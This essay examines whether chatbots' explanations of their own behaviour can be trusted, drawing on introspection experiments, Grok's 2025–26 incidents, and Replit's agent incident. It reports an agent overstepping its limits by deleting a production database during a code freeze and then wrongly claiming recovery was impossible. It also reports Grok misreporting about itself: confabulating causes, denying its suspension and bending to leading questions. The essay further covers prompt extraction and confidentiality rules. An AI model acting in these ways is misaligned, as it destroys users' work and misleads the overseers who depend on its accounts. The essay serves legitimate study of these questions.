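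Another experiment bears on whether a chatbot can report whether it meant to say something. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but when he also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the word, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model's answer depends on its earlier activations as well as the text. It also shows that the model can report an intention that someone else planted.

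#### Noticing a problem without knowing its source

Singh and colleagues asked whether models that pass Lindsey's main test detect changes to their activations specifically or just detect anything unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activations unchanged but included a line in the prompt saying that the model was obsessed with a concept. Lindsey had tested Claude, whose activations only Anthropic can change, so they used models with downloadable weights.

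Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell ordinary trials from those with planted concepts, but they often reported planted thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added manipulation through text as a possible answer, Llama performed at about chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the earlier successes, but they do not claim that the models have no self-knowledge.

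*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives some support to the view that chatbots can report on their own internal states. Its experiments changed a model's activations without changing the visible text, then traced how the change led to a report. The results suggest that the model processes information about its state before it answers, instead of simply turning an unusual signal into words. According to the study, noticing an anomaly could still be the first step.

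On 14 May, Grok gave CNBC two possible sources for its behavior, "programming or training data". During an incident, a model may correctly detect that something is wrong but be unable to tell whether the cause is an unusual prompt or a change inside the model. Singh and colleagues' experiment is the closest test so far of whether models can tell these causes apart, although it involved a different kind of internal change. The models failed to do so.

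A model can sometimes infer a hidden setting from its own text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly inferred its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. They regard this as a minimal example of introspection, but they reject another example, in which a model described the process behind its creative writing. A high temperature can show in the text, but a poem contains no record of how the model composed it.

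### From tests to the Replit incident

Most of these experiments use set tasks in which the cause of the model's behaviour is known. The researchers have the prompt, question the same model in the same conversation and can run it again with one thing changed. Someone investigating a public incident usually has only the chatbot's answers, often given after the company has changed the prompt or the model. The experiments therefore give no error rate that an investigator could apply to a particular statement, but they show which parts of it to doubt most.

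In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software on request. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes that Lemkin had declared. The agent then wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds." It said it had run unauthorized commands, violated an instruction to wait for human approval, and panicked when its queries came back empty.

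According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin later tried the rollback, and it worked.

The evidence differs for each part of this confession. An agent's context normally includes the commands it has run and the user's instructions, so this agent could have copied the details of the deletion and the order it violated from there. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which held the live records. The empty queries may also have been in the context. People often blame panic for rash mistakes, so a model trained on their writing could easily offer panic as an explanation whether or not anything similar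 had happened inside the agent.

Masad announced an automatic separation between the development and live databases, better rollback tools, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. None of these remedies addressed panic. An agent without access to live data cannot delete it, whatever its reasons. Someone who took the confession of panic as the full explanation might have tried to make the agent calmer and left its access unchanged.

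The statement about recovery was wrong because it concerned a part of the service outside the model. The Stack quotes Replit's guide, which says a rollback reverses "any database changes" as well as edits to the code. But the guide also says a rollback affects the development environment, and the lost data was in production, so even an agent that had read the guide might have been unsure. Lemkin could find out only by trying the rollback.

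Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have "found out … it was wrong". He probably meant the agent's claim that the data was gone for good, since Masad's statement confirms the deletion itself. Either way, he treated the agent's statements as a single account and came to distrust all of it, including the accurate part about the deletion.

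### How far Edwards's argument holds

In August 2025, Benj Edwards of Ars Technica argued against asking chatbots about their mistakes. His article, reprinted by Creative Collaboration as *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), points out that chance affects every answer, so a model may describe its own abilities differently each time someone asks. He also notes that layers of a chatbot product other than the model shape what the chatbot says.

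Both points apply to explanations. Replit's recovery tools and the decision to briefly suspend Grok were in another layer, and Grok gave several incompatible reasons for its suspension. The experiments show a further problem that doesn't depend on chance. Even if GPT-5.2 repeated its principle of not taking active measures every time, the principle would still not explain its choices.

Edwards's argument applies less to recitation, because chance has little effect when a model copies text from its context, as the tests with random codes showed. Answers that vary therefore suggest that the model has no fixed text to copy. The point about layers still applies, since some instructions go only to other programs, as may have happened with Gemini's image requests.

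Asking a chatbot for its instructions can therefore produce evidence that asking it to explain its behaviour cannot. In February 2025, Grok's users would have learned much less if they had only asked it why it answered as it did and had never seen the line about Musk and Trump in its prompt.

Developers are also trying to improve these explanations. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes an MIT Technology Review report on a model that OpenAI trained to describe how it carried out a task. According to the report, the model admits any bad behavior most of the time. Such training might help with an agent like Replit's, whose actions are in its context, but it would not give the agent knowledge of the recovery system.

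A chatbot's explanation can also suggest an experiment, even if it proves nothing alone. If Gemma said that the names "max" and "min" had misled it, anyone with access to the model could rename them and count the errors. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at one to two dollars. Grok's claim that an instruction made it talk about South Africa was also testable, but only xAI could remove the instruction. The company in effect ran the experiment when it withdrew the altered prompt, and the replies about South Africa stopped.

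## How searches, questions and company rules shape self-reports

A chatbot's account of itself can vary with web search results, hints in the user's question, and the developer's instructions about what not to disclose, even when the facts stay the same. Grok provides examples of all three between July 2025 and January 2026.

### What a search brings back

The "MechaHitler" meme that Grok 4 found when it searched for its surname came from an older version of Grok, which posted antisemitic remarks on X on 8 July 2025 and called itself by that name. In a statement that Willison reproduces, xAI blamed the behavior on lines in the bot's prompt. Grok 4 came out on the evening of 9 July.

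xAI disclosed a second fault along with the surname search, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, and it then looked up what xAI or Musk had said.

Willison (2025) describes in *Grok* how he asked Grok 4 to name, in one word, the side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The reasoning shown to him included the remark that "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence". Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, it searched for Grok's own reported views instead and answered "Palestine". In both cases, Grok 4 presented a position it had apparently just looked up as its own opinion.

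The first answer alone might have suggested a hidden instruction to follow Musk, and Willison looked for one. Grok 4 readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt called for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should look for his views. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. By then, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company had added a comment to the prompt that described the behavior as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself.

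#### The loop

Searches can also lead a chatbot to repeat rumors as if it knew them firsthand. After a chatbot does something odd, users post guesses about the cause. When someone then asks the chatbot about it, its software searches for the subject and adds the guesses to its context. The chatbot restates one of them in the first person, so "Musk probably ordered this" becomes "I was instructed to do this". Users post screenshots of the reply, journalists quote it, and the next search finds the same guess, which the chatbot now appears to have confirmed. By then, the original poster's name and doubts have usually been lost.

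Parts of this loop appeared in May 2025, when Grok cited a user's post accusing Musk and later retrieved news coverage of its own confession. The Hill's article on X's brief suspension of Grok's account that August quotes a statement that explains the suspension by citing what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts". If Grok later searched for the reason, it could find this article and cite The Hill for a claim that began with Grok.

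#### xAI's remedy and its side effects

xAI tried to break the loop by editing Grok 4's prompt. Besides the warning that outside sources about Grok "cannot be trusted", the new text directs the model to avoid searching on such questions, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". In a separate edit, the company required responses to "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

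These lines influence what Grok says about itself as much as the meme did. If a user asks why Grok misbehaved last week, a model that follows the new rule will not look for news reports, and its weights and system prompt are unlikely to cover last week. It could admit that it doesn't know, guess, or deny that anything happened. The rule treats an accurate newspaper report the same as a joke on X. If Grok says that its views come from its own independent analysis, it may only be paraphrasing xAI's prompt.

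### What the question supplies

The wording of a question can affect both what a chatbot looks up and what it answers. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok 4 ran three web searches and two searches of X, then wrote a long reply with a table of arguments from both sides instead of the one-word answer he had requested.

#### The August 2025 suspension

On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. When users asked Grok why, it gave several reasons besides the glitch and the July incidents. In screenshots that Gizmodo (2025) could not verify, Grok said X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. BOOM's *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears* found that Grok said in French that users had mass-reported it for quoting statistics on homicide rates by race. In Portuguese, it suggested "bugs or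 mass reports".

One reason Grok gave for its suspension had some outside support. The London Economic (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok said it had broken X's media policy by identifying a person in adult content. The same article cites Rolling Stone's finding that Grok's last reply before the suspension went to a user who wanted to know the name of a woman in a pornographic video. Grok may have found that reply by searching, or it may have guessed. The match doesn't establish the cause, because X gave no official explanation and Musk said only that the suspension was a "dumb error".

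Grok also denied that it had been suspended. One reply began "No, it's not true," so the user had evidently asked whether it was. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that Grok suggested screenshots of the suspended account were "fabricated", and that in another reply it argued that it couldn't be answering if X had suspended it. Grok was able to answer because the suspension had ended. A month earlier, xAI had edited a prompt file for Grok 4 to tell it to distrust outside evidence, but it is unclear whether the bot on X was using the same text.

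Grok gave a more elaborate explanation when a reporter for the news agency AFP questioned it. In the AFP article, which JusticeInfo published as *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, Grok said that a July update had loosened its filters, which led it to speak bluntly about Gaza and set off "hate speech" flags. It also accused Musk and xAI of "constantly fiddling with my settings". Musk said that Grok did not know why X had suspended it. If so, all of its explanations were guesses, including any that were correct.

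The article also says that David Caswell, an AI expert, asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt, and Grok named Musk as "most likely". Caswell's question assumed that someone had changed the prompt, much as CNBC's question in May had contained the accusation that Grok then endorsed.

#### Experiments with leading questions

Chance can explain some of the variety in Grok's answers, but models also tend to shift their answers toward what the user seems to believe, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy to be common in commercial assistants and to come partly from training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

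*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a direct test in which models answered factual questions with and without a wrong belief attached, for example that the capital of France is London. Adding the belief increased errors, both for the original models and for versions trained to be warmer. The warm versions' error rate was higher than the originals' by 6.8 percentage points on plain questions, 11 points when the question included a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. People who question a chatbot after a scandal are often upset and usually already have a theory about what happened.

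*Not One Belief* separates the user's disagreement ("I think you are wrong") from the answer the user proposes ("London"), which such experiments usually combine. For short factual questions, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect. If this holds for self-reports, the name in "Did Musk order this?" matters more than the questioner's tone, and even a skeptical question could lead the chatbot to name him.

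The study also found that challenging models without proposing an answer, such as by asking "Are you sure?", led them to give up correct answers. Neither challenging them nor asking again corrected wrong ones. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot correctly recites its instruction to recommend the shop's own editions, and a suspicious customer keeps asking whether that is true. The chatbot may take it back. If it had invented the instruction, the same questions would be unlikely to make it correct itself.

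These experiments used questions with known answers, which a model may have learned in training. A chatbot asked why X suspended its account has no such knowledge to weigh against the user's suggestion, so the suggestion probably has more influence. Sycophancy is also harder to identify in this situation. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), which examines how conformity varies with a model's uncertainty, Kim and colleagues treat a model's first answer as its own assessment and any later shift as sycophancy. During an incident, the first answer may be a guess, so a chatbot that changes its story under pressure has not necessarily abandoned something it knew.

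### What the company lets the chatbot disclose

Developers often include a line in the system prompt that forbids the chatbot to reveal the rest. This line is weak evidence that the prompt contains anything embarrassing. When xAI published the code of its coding agent in 2026, Willison found such a line in the prompt of a subagent, a helper that handles part of a task, but not in the main agent's prompt. A company trying to protect a secret would be very unlikely to omit the line from the main prompt, or to publish the code.

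Grok 4's prompt had a milder rule, which was to leave its guidelines out of responses "unless the user explicitly asks for them". A chatbot with a rule like this will normally follow an instruction without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention in ordinary replies isn't evidence that there is no such instruction.

#### Declining and denying

A chatbot can protect its prompt by declining to show it or by falsely claiming not to have one. Declining leaves open what the prompt contains, while a false denial may send an investigator looking elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between the two in their guidelines for how their models should behave.

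OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or the businesses building on its models can change. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to refuse when a user probes for confidential instructions, without confirming or denying what the instructions contain. It also told them not to lie to the user. A model that followed both rules would give the same refusal whether its instructions were scandalous or routine.

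OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in September 2025 the company clarified the passages on keeping system and developer messages confidential, which appear in the chapters on staying within bounds and seeking the truth. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance is relevant to questions like Caswell's, which assume that somebody tampered with the prompt. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates a further update to 29 October 2026.

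In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits never to use hidden system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment doesn't cover chatbots that other businesses build on OpenAI models, and ChatGPT users can't check whether OpenAI keeps it without seeing the prompt. Willison (2026) described Anthropic in April as the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, although xAI had begun posting Grok's on GitHub a year earlier.

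Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to decline to share a system prompt and to decline to say which company's AI a product runs on, but not to deny being Claude or imply that it is a different model. The constitution also says Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, so claiming to have no system prompt would violate that standard if Claude could see one.

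#### Whether models obey

Models are bad at keeping secrets, as the experiment with random codes showed. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) studies a less obvious failure, in which a model involuntarily leaks a secret through its other writing. The secrets were single words, and the researchers tested how an instruction to hide them changed what models wrote.

Tests of leaking don't measure how often a model denies having something to hide. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. The researchers asked censored models, after an answer, whether they had just said anything inaccurate or left out key facts. Another model sorted the replies into confessions, replies that stood by the answer, and others, including refusals to evaluate it. A reply that defended the answer as consistent with policy counted as standing by it.

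The separate category for refusals is useful because people often treat a refusal as an admission. When a chatbot says "I can't discuss that", it hasn't revealed what its instructions contain.

#### Grok 4 Heavy's missing prompt

In July 2025, an anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt. After 98 seconds, the chatbot replied that it was unable to show the prompt. The user then asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok 4 Heavy answered "Yes."

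AI researcher Jeremy Howard shared the exchange. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) at first took it as evidence of a new secrecy measure. This would have been a reversal for xAI, whose engineer Igor Babuschkin had once written, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Users also reported that Grok 4 Heavy sometimes began to print the prompt and then stopped, as if another program had cut it off.

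Willison later added a more ordinary explanation. Grok's system prompt contains tags in angle brackets, which web pages use for formatting, and the chat window apparently failed to display them properly. When another user asked Grok 4 Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores, it produced text in the style of a system prompt.

Grok 4 Heavy said "Yes" to a reason the user had suggested. If the display was at fault, the "Yes" was wrong. A chatbot's context includes the text it has written but not the user's screen, so Grok 4 Heavy could not have known that part of its answer was missing.

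The display fault fits the interrupted answers better than the first reply, "Unable to show system prompt", which contains no tags and displayed normally. Grok 4 Heavy may have had a rule against showing the prompt after all, or it may have learned in training to refuse such requests. The text obtained with underscores doesn't settle this, since it could have come from a web search.

### The "apology" of January 2026

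A user can also dictate the kind of statement a chatbot makes. In late December 2025, X users were asking Grok to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok was posting the results publicly. On 28 December, it produced a sexualized image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16.

A user then asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note" explaining the incident to people who lacked the context. Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the incident, called it "a failure in safeguards", and added that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and that critics should "deal with it". Orland (2026) notes in *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* that both statements appeared within 24 hours. Both began "Dear Community".

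Many news organizations reported the first statement as Grok's position, and some treated it as the company's. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects the headlines. Reuters wrote that Grok "says safeguard lapses led to images" of minors, Newsweek wrote that it "Apologizes", and CNBC wrote that it was "urgently fixing" the problem. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that most of the coverage did not mention the request that produced the apology.

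Some claims in the apology were better supported than others. Grok had posted the image itself, so the image and the date may have been in its context, and other reporting confirms that it made the picture. The apology also mentioned a review at xAI, but Grok had no access to what staff there were doing. Companies usually promise a review when they apologize, so a model asked to write an apology would include one whether or not it was under way.

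The company's own position was different. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) found no official acknowledgment on 2 January in the feeds of Grok, xAI, Musk or X Safety, the platform's safety team. Reuters asked xAI for comment and got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X Safety responded the next day, blaming the users who had requested illegal images and offering no apology for Grok.

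The promised fix did not appear in Grok's output either. On 6 January, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or states of undress in under five minutes, according to a Wired count quoted by Techdirt. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the preceding nine days. X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it announced a ban on requests for revealing images of real people. By then Reuters had changed its headline, but the article's web address still contained the original wording.

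## What developers' statements establish

Many news outlets treated Grok's January 2026 apology as a company statement, though xAI had said nothing. A statement from xAI would have been better evidence, because a company's staff can consult records that never enter a chatbot's context. But staff choose which of those records to describe, and the prompts they publish may differ from the ones in use at the time.

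### Records that only the developer has

Software companies normally keep prompts the way they keep program code, in a system that stores every version and records who changed each line, when, and who approved it. An engineer with access can look up what a prompt contained at a given time. The company may also have logs of the full text the model received before a particular reply, including anything other software added. To find out whether someone had permission to make a change, managers can read staff messages and question the people involved. In February 2025, Igor Babuschkin of xAI reported that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone. According to Fortune, he also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point". Staff records could support that claim, but Grok's prompt wouldn't show who was involved in changing it.

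The developer can also rerun the system with one line of the prompt deleted, a test called an *ablation*. Outsiders can run similar tests on a model they can download, as researchers did with Gemma, but for a commercial chatbot they usually lack the exact prompt, the model version and the surrounding software.

An ablation shows what a line did in combination with everything else left in place. Suppose a chatbot writes hateful replies only if its prompt tells it both to match the tone of a conversation and to be unafraid of giving offense. Deleting either line stops the replies. If the company names only the first line, its finding is accurate, but readers will conclude that the second was harmless.

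### Reasons to doubt a company's account

Legal exposure gives a company a reason to say little. In January 2026, X blamed users for the sexualized images that Grok had made of children. Two months later, three teenagers filed a class action against xAI, alleging that Grok's image generator had used photos of them to produce child sexual abuse material, according to *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. Plaintiffs could quote any admission that safeguards had failed, a risk the company avoids by blaming users.

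Concern for its reputation affects what a company emphasizes. Babuschkin added in February 2025 that the employee who changed the prompt had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." This may have been true, but the remark drew attention to a competitor and away from the fact that one person could change the prompt without review. Three months later, someone got around xAI's review process again.

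A statement can also be accurate but narrower than readers assume. On 15 January 2026, X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Future of Life Institute notes that The Guardian then found people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. The announcement covered only the account, so it may have been correct as worded, but it did not mean that Grok had stopped making these images.

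Developers' statements can also be hasty, because the public wants an explanation before the investigation is over. In July 2025, Elon Musk and xAI gave different explanations of the same incident within four days.

### xAI's account of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, the company added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. The line was gone from the published prompt by that evening, according to a copy of The Verge's report posted on TechYes. Grok's replies on X stopped the same evening.

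Musk's explanation the next day was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A longer account followed on 12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its main claim, that an update to "an upstream code path" had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. "Upstream" suggests software that prepares the model's input. The update ran for 16 hours and brought back "a set of deprecated instructions", meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use.

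According to the account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, "multiple ablations and experiments" identified three lines as the main causes. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. Together, by this account, they led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, to reinforce leanings users had already shown, and to follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful.

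xAI's July account is much more informative than its statement about the South Africa incident in May. It gives the wording of the change and the time it ended, both missing from the May statement, along with a mechanism and a method that can isolate causes. It also reflects badly on the company. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, but the 16-hour period ended at about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after they knew.

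The update made Grok refer to existing posts on X even when they contained extremist views, according to Gold's CNN report, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Some outside observations fit this account. CBS News reports that users had already pointed out that Grok had misidentified someone as "Cindy Steinberg" and seemed to be taking its information from far-right troll accounts.

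The account's main weakness is that xAI did not publish the experiments, so nobody outside the company knows how many posts it tested or how often the hateful replies appeared with each line removed. xAI also attributes part of the behavior to an instruction it quotes as "follow the tone and context", but none of the three lines it lists contains that phrase. The phrase is probably a paraphrase of the second line, though it could come from a fourth line that xAI did not list.

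The three lines that xAI blamed do not include the "politically incorrect" line, which it removed from the published prompt on 8 July. xAI may have removed that line as a precaution and then found that it made no difference, or the line may have contributed to the behavior and xAI left it out of its explanation. This matters because staff had added the line deliberately a few days earlier, whereas the other three had, by xAI's own account, come back by accident. The ablation results would probably show which explanation is right.

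#### Rival explanations

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. KnowTechie's *Grok and xAI apologize for “horrific behavior”* reports that he rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, on the grounds that it had started producing hateful content without provocation.

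This objection counts heavily against Musk's explanation. If no one in a thread had posted anything bigoted, Grok was not complying with anybody. It counts less against xAI's account, because the company also said the instructions had made Grok ignore its values in order to be engaging, which could happen in any thread. Johnston's examples, however, count against the claims about matching the tone of earlier posts.

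Another objection is that the fault may lie in the model rather than its instructions. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a system prompt, because a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk partly agreed. On the day xAI published its explanation, he wrote that hours of work on Grok's instructions had not fixed the problem, which he blamed on "garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative). The foundation model is the trained model underneath the product.

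These claims are compatible with xAI's account because they concern a different question. If the model's weights were the same on 6 July and 8 July, only a change in its input can explain why the posts began when they did. The weights may explain why a few lines about tone had such an extreme effect. xAI's ablations could identify the trigger without showing how easily the model could be set off, and the published account does not discuss this. A month later, *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, observed that what had really happened "seems to depend on who you ask".

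### Who wrote the posts on @grok

Readers also had to work out who wrote the 12 July text, because it appeared on @grok, the X account on which the chatbot answers users. Engadget attributed it to the "Grok team" and Gold to the company, while Willison more cautiously credited "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler".

Around 8 July, the account carried two very different kinds of post. In one, Grok called its antisemitic remarks "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration, swiftly deleted". In another, the account said, "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok", and that xAI had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. An Associated Press report in Salina Post (2025) attributes the second post only to "the Grok account". CBS News attributes it to xAI, DW reports that Grok said it, and The Express Tribune's *Musk’s xAI deletes Grok posts after hate speech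 backlash* calls it "a post attributed to the AI system".

A reader who takes both posts as xAI's will think the company blamed an earlier version of the model on Tuesday and a set of old instructions on Saturday. Only the second explanation came from the company. The first came from the chatbot itself, and nothing in xAI's account supports it.

The wording of a post is weak evidence of who wrote it. The notice switches between "we" and "xAI", and Grok's own replies also refer to xAI by name. Technical detail is weak evidence too, since Grok gave Mediaite an elaborate but false explanation about embeddings in May. Whether the post replies to a user is better evidence. Grok normally writes when someone tags it, so a post that nobody asked for probably has a human author. Screenshots often cut off the user's request, as they did when Grok's "heartfelt apology" of January 2026 circulated.

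xAI staff very probably wrote the account of 12 July. The model had no access to the deployment times and internal test results it contains, and xAI does not appear to have disowned the text. The company could have avoided the doubt by publishing it under its own name, as it did three days later when it explained why Grok 4 had searched for its surname and for Musk's opinions.

### The line missing from the published prompts

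By July, xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub for almost two months. On 10 July, Willison used them to look for the cause of the antisemitic posts. His best guess was that two of the published instructions had caused them: the "politically incorrect" line and one that told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

Two days later xAI blamed different lines. Willison checked the history of the published prompts and found that one of those lines, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, had never appeared there. He had used the repository as intended, but it had led him to the wrong text.

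A published prompt is therefore weaker evidence of what the model read than of what the company chose to publish. Even an accurate copy of the prompt file can differ from the model's input, because other software assembles that input. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, describes the published files as templates that the software fills in. xAI said the July fault was in a code path. If xAI had retired the three lines before it began publishing in May, they would never have appeared in the repository, and the faulty update could have put them into Grok's context without anyone editing the published file.

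The line's absence from the repository does not show that xAI meant to hide it. Staff updated the repository by hand, so an accident or a delay would leave the same gap as a deliberate omission. xAI itself disclosed the line, which is some evidence against concealment, but it did so after a worldwide scandal, when it had to offer some explanation.

The gap also does not show what xAI wanted from Grok. Someone at the company once wrote a line telling the chatbot not to fear offending people, presumably to make it blunter than its competitors. xAI did not say who wrote the line, when, or why the company stopped using it. The claim that the update brought it back "unexpectedly" is about what staff expected, and a complete copy of the prompt could not confirm or refute that.

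### The promise to publish every change

After the South Africa incident, xAI promised that the public would be able to review Grok's prompts and "give feedback to every prompt change", Newsday reported. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote in her essay on the incident, *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, that publication could be a positive step or "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". She wanted companies to publish prompts with their version history, disclose manual changes made after training, and keep audit trails of what their models produce.

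The repository was sometimes useful. Reporters could see that xAI had added the "politically incorrect" line over one weekend and removed it the following Tuesday. When xAI told Grok 4 to distrust outside sources about itself, the edits were on GitHub by the time the company announced them, and Willison could quote the new lines and link to each change. But because xAI updated the repository manually, a line could be in use before it was published, or never be published at all. After the July failure, Willison urged xAI to have the repository update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

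The repository stayed open after it became embarrassing, although DiResta had feared it would close. By November 2025 it held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds for programmers who use its models, according to Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

The repository was last updated in December 2025, according to the institute's summer 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. SourcePulse's tracking data also showed no changes for six months and rated the project's responsiveness as inactive, although the summary on the same page still described it as actively updated. There is no public explanation for the pause. The prompts probably did change in that time, because by spring 2026 outsiders were circulating what they took to be the prompt for Grok 4.2, a newer model that is missing from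 the institute's list of the repository's contents.

xAI does not seem to have written the promise into its formal policy on severe risks. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, last updated on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) names four kinds of information it "may publish" for the sake of transparency. These are its adherence to the framework, test results, its own use of AI, and surveys of its employees. System prompts are not among them, though the company describes them elsewhere in the document as one of its safeguards. It also reserves the right to redact what it publishes. The framework mainly covers dangers such as weapons and loss of control, so the omission does not withdraw the promise made in May. It does mean that an investigator can't cite the framework to hold xAI to it.

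### What other developers publish

Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute examined in 2026, only Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' system prompts. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not. The institute pointed out in 2025 that when anyone can download a model's weights, whoever runs the model can choose the prompt. But DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) did not disclose the prompts in their own hosted services.

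Anthropic released the Claude 3 prompt as a one-off in March 2024. That August, it began publishing the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and committed to logging changes. By June 2026, its page covered 13 models, with up to four prompt versions per model.

Dated versions help investigators find out which prompt was running on a particular day. With a complete log, Zhang and colleagues could have checked whether Claude had misquoted its March 2024 prompt or Anthropic had edited it.

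Anthropic's page doesn't cover the service for programmers. It also omits the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, which make up most of the extra text in leaked prompts. Someone investigating an incident that involved Claude's search tool would find little about that tool in the official text. As with xAI, readers also have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

Even a complete and current prompt would not reveal changes made through training. In *Make The Prompt Public*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters argue that flagrant abuses have so far involved quick changes to prompts because training is too slow and finicky for a chief executive's passing whim. A company with a careful plan to manipulate public opinion could use training instead, which would be subtler and would get around any rule requiring it to publish prompts. The forecasters therefore also want companies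 to publish their specifications, the documents that describe the values they are trying to instill. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec but not ChatGPT's system prompt, so outsiders can compare the chatbot's behavior with the company's intentions but not with the instructions it actually receives.

### Disclosure and extraction

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, holds that only disclosure by the company can reveal a chatbot's prompts. The July incident strongly supports this view. Willison follows extracted prompts closely, yet two days after the antisemitic posts he was still working from the published files. Once xAI had withdrawn the faulty update, the three lines were no longer in Grok's context. Questioning Grok could then have recovered them only by luck or through a search, and only xAI could go back and find what instructions Grok had been given.

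Others think that extraction by users makes companies disclose their instructions, or corrects companies that disclose them badly. Their best example is the instruction about Musk and Trump, which xAI had not announced and reversed only after Grok's output revealed it. In the May incident, outsiders suspected an edited prompt before xAI admitted to one, and Platformer judged that the company's statement, though short on details, essentially confirmed their theory. Anthropic also confirmed its document about Claude's values only after a user had extracted it.

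Extraction is also the only public source of system prompts for companies that don't publish them. Mintlify's *System Prompts Leaks*, a guide to one large collection, lists prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. These texts have the same weaknesses as any instructions a chatbot recites, but outsiders can ask the company about them.

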